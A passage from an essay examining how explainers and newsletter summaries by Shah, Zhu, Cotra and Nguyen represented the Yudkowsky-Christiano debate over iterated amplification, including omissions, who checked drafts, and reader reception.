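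Christiano replied that they agreed on this point, since nobody was claiming to have finished, and that what mattered was which directions were most promising. In his general comment at the top of the critique, he had already called all the difficulties legitimate. He had the impression that Yudkowsky considered them about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, but he didn't clearly understand why.

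Christiano also argued that most of these difficulties would affect MIRI's alternatives too. MIRI was studying subjects such as decision theory and how to reason about unproven mathematical claims. He expected this to help a little, but he didn't think it would make it much easier to oversee an AI or to keep harmful aims out of it. He called such work "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He thought it could avoid them only if developers gave up large-scale machine learning, which he considered a very serious handicap. He felt he was making steady progress and saw no reason to give up the direct approach before people had properly tried it.

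This is a good argument about what to work on, and if it is right, the global objection gives nobody a reason to switch to MIRI's research. But it doesn't answer the objection, because the scheme could fail as described and still be the best thing available to study. Both men came close to saying so.

Christiano's other reasons for optimism help explain why he could concede so much. In the interview with AI Impacts, he described several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. The alignment problem might not be serious, people might cope with it simply by trying, researchers might solve it on paper, or people might refuse to build dangerous AI.

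A plan that needs four independent conditions, each 70% likely, works about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If any one of four independent hopes is enough, and each is only 30% likely, the chance of success is about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). Christiano's list is about whether AI turns out well at all, so it doesn't make his scheme more likely to work. He noted that the hopes aren't independent, because people incompetent enough to fail at one would be more likely to fail at the others. Still, someone who thinks any one of several hopes could be enough will find a long list of difficulties less alarming than someone who thinks a single plan must survive them all.

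### From an argument to a list

Each of the four challenges in Shah's summary ends with Christiano's reply, so a reader finds an answer to every problem. Yudkowsky also got an answer to every problem in his conversations with Christiano, but his complaint, which Shah's format leaves out, was that the answers didn't fit together.

It also hides how much the answers depend on each other. In the critique, Christiano's replies about inexact imitation and untrustworthy networks both cite the essay *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance*. If those techniques fail, he loses both answers. Shah also leaves out the remark that everything depends on amplification, which his first two items call into question.

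Besides the global objection, Shah omits the verdict, the praise, the advice to donors, and one of Christiano's better replies, that MIRI's alternatives face the same problems. These omissions don't all favour one side. Leaving out the verdict makes Yudkowsky seem milder than he was, but leaving out the praise makes him seem more hostile.

Shah had to leave things out because the issue covered many other items. He made this one a highlight and told subscribers that the original was worth reading as "a good explanation of common critiques". Anyone who followed the link would have met the global objection in the first paragraph. These are good reasons for leaving out the details of the Chinese Room or the arithmetic of 14 million samples, but weaker ones for leaving out the global objection, which Yudkowsky had stated in one 18-word sentence. Busy people use a digest to decide what to read,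 and they needed to know that Yudkowsky thought the whole plan failed.

Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* also covers problems one at a time, but many of its questions address a weakness in the previous answer, leading from imitation to audits and then to corrigibility. A patient reader can see how much the parts of the scheme depend on each other, although none of the questions is about whether all the answers can be true at once.

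At the end, Zhu asks how close the agenda is to completion, answers "Not very close," and warns that people often confuse Christiano's optimism about his agenda with a belief that he has solved the problem. This is the clearest general caution in any of the three explainers, but Zhu says only that the work is unfinished, which is close to the milder claim that Yudkowsky was careful to reject.

The FAQ also puts MIRI's research at two points in the plan. In Zhu's hopeful scenario, two countries in an arms race build AIs by Christiano's method and use them to negotiate a treaty. In the peace that follows, researchers solve foundational problems such as those on MIRI's agenda. But Zhu later suggests that Christiano's method needs MIRI-style research to work. If so, researchers would have to do some of that work before building the AIs.

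### Who checked the texts

Christiano read drafts of the FAQ and asked Zhu to correct what Zhu described as serious errors. Zhu had already gone over the agenda with Christiano many times, so people who knew it less well were probably making similar mistakes without finding out. Zhu later added a note near the top saying that Christiano had no major disagreements with the text and endorsed it as a reasonable account.

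The endorsement was useful to critics such as Yudkowsky, who had held off on a long argument until he knew Christiano's position. A reply to his comment pointed him to the new note. Without the note, he could have spent days refuting Zhu's opinions and then learned that Christiano didn't share them.

None of the three explainers mentions a check by Yudkowsky or by anyone acting for MIRI. Zhu thanks Christiano, Shah and four others for suggestions and feedback, but not Yudkowsky. Christiano hosted Cotra's introduction on his blog and later admitted that one of its conditions was badly worded, so he evidently hadn't checked every sentence.

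There is also no sign that either man saw Shah's summary of the critique before it went out. If Christiano had seen a draft, he would probably have caught its mistake about his first reply, which he later corrected in the LessWrong comments.

It makes sense that Christiano did most of the checking, because these texts were mainly about his ideas. But the FAQ consists of objections and answers, and as far as the text shows, nobody on the objecting side confirmed that the objections were the right ones. Few people could have checked both sides. Christiano told AI Impacts that people tended to understand one side or the other, and that even those who had tried hard to understand MIRI mostly didn't. He also said MIRI hadn't engaged with the clearest statement of his hopes from two years earlier, and took part of the blame for not having written a better one.

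The explainers weren't simply partisans of Christiano, though. In *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018), Shah recommended the FAQ but declined to summarise it because of its length and scope. He didn't mention that he had given Zhu feedback, a minor omission in such a small field. In the same issue he summarised another new post by Zhu, which makes a case for MIRI's kind of research. The post argues that an AI that rewrites itself has to prove, under reasonable assumptions, that each change is good, and that it isn't enough to think very hard about the change and find no problem. Zhu compares meeting this standard to observing the Earth for one day and then building a spacecraft that lands on Mars.

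The FAQ explains corrigibility as a kind of extreme caution and says that extreme caution is robust, whereas in the other post it isn't enough. The two don't contradict each other outright, because Zhu was discussing different situations, and Christiano's AIs would have overseers checking them. But a subscriber who read both would have better understood why MIRI was worried than one who read only the FAQ.

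Shah explained Zhu's argument for proofs clearly before disagreeing with it. He expected mistakes in a powerful AI to make it perform worse rather than turn it against people, because he doubted that such systems would look as if they were maximising a single score. The item does more to explain why somebody would hold MIRI's view than his May summary of Yudkowsky's critique did.

### The summary that Shah sent for checking

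Shah worked differently in November 2021, when he summarised a long debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment. He emailed both of them a draft and asked whether he had misrepresented them, explaining that conversations are much harder to summarise accurately than posts or papers. Yudkowsky's 2018 critique was a post, but it was also partly a conversation because it had Christiano's replies inserted.

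Shah and Yudkowsky includes the draft and the corrections, and the final version appeared in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2022). These were the main changes:

| Subject | Draft | Published version | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of Yudkowsky's argument | His "main argument" | His argument "in this dialogue" | Yudkowsky |
| When to expect catastrophe | Unless people find a way to constrain the AI's goals | "By default" | Yudkowsky |
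| Using limited AI for alignment research | "Plausible, but seems unlikely" to work | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already | Yudkowsky |
| AI that only states plans | Perhaps an improvement, "but not a big one" | Shah removed the concession | Yudkowsky |
| Ngo's safer systems | "Narrow AI" that could save the world but not destroy it | AI without "world-destroying intelligence and agency" | Ngo |

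In the third and fourth rows, Shah had made Yudkowsky sound less certain than he was, and Yudkowsky corrected him. Yudkowsky would probably also have objected to the softened fourth item of the 2018 summary. Ngo corrected Shah too, because Shah had attributed to him an argument he didn't accept. Ngo said that plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI in ways that could destroy the world.

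Even after the checking, readers of the summary don't learn how much Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on this argument. Shah asked whether it was Yudkowsky's main argument, one of several independent ones, or just the topic that happened to come up, and he thought his readers would want to know. He said that if Yudkowsky couldn't tell him, he would describe it as the argument in this dialogue, which is accurate and is what he published. Yudkowsky also added a request to the published debate that people stop presenting any one point as his main idea, and remarked that summaries were plausibly a major way for such a long dialogue to spread.

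Checking may also have taken time. Shah sent the draft on 6 November and the podcast version of the newsletter came out on 23 January, whereas in 2018 he had covered the critique within two days. Someone writing a weekly digest can't wait for authors to approve every item, but Shah could have sent Yudkowsky and Christiano four short items and asked both for corrections.

### What readers made of them

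Readers found both the explainers and the critique helpful. One described the FAQ as one of the big public steps in clarifying what Christiano was talking about. LessWrong later held a vote on the best posts of 2018, and *2018 review voting results* ranked the FAQ in the top ten of the 20 posts about AI. A reader with little spare time commented on the July newsletter to thank Shah for helping them stay informed.

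The critique was also a good explainer. One reader found it really helpful to see Christiano's ideas in the words of a researcher who was sincerely trying to say why they didn't convince him, alongside Christiano's replies, and still thought about it often. When LessWrong's moderators featured the post, they praised it for taking real objections into account but found it quite long. It was long because it let each man answer the other in full, and many people would have read Shah's version instead for that reason.

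In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, written in 2019 and published a year later, Chi Nguyen reviewed the existing explanations and thought none was both easy to understand and complete. She found Cotra's post and a video by Robert Miles easy to follow but limited in scope and short on detail. She thought Zhu's FAQ clarified important points without setting them in the context of the whole agenda, and that a podcast interview with Christiano explained some of his intuitions but wasn't comprehensive. Her complaint about the FAQ resembles the global objection, since both concern how the parts fit together. Her list of main resources included no critic's work.

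Nguyen had no background in machine learning and spent about four weeks writing her explanation, aiming to be "wrong rather than vague". Christiano reviewed the first third to half of it, and she inserted his comments word for word, although they made it harder to read. She said his review didn't mean he endorsed any of it.

Christiano's comments show readers where a careful outsider went wrong. Nguyen says the scheme aims to prevent catastrophic mistakes, but Christiano comments that it is meant only to prevent intentional catastrophic actions. She describes an AI that improves itself for anything from seconds to millennia, and he says that the rounds happen alongside ordinary training and take exactly as long. She also reports his view that a corrigible AI is always trying to do what its operator wants, and he answers that he doesn't really think this is true, "though I may well have said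 it". Her source was something he wrote in April 2018, so even an accurate summary of his posts could misstate what he believed a year later.
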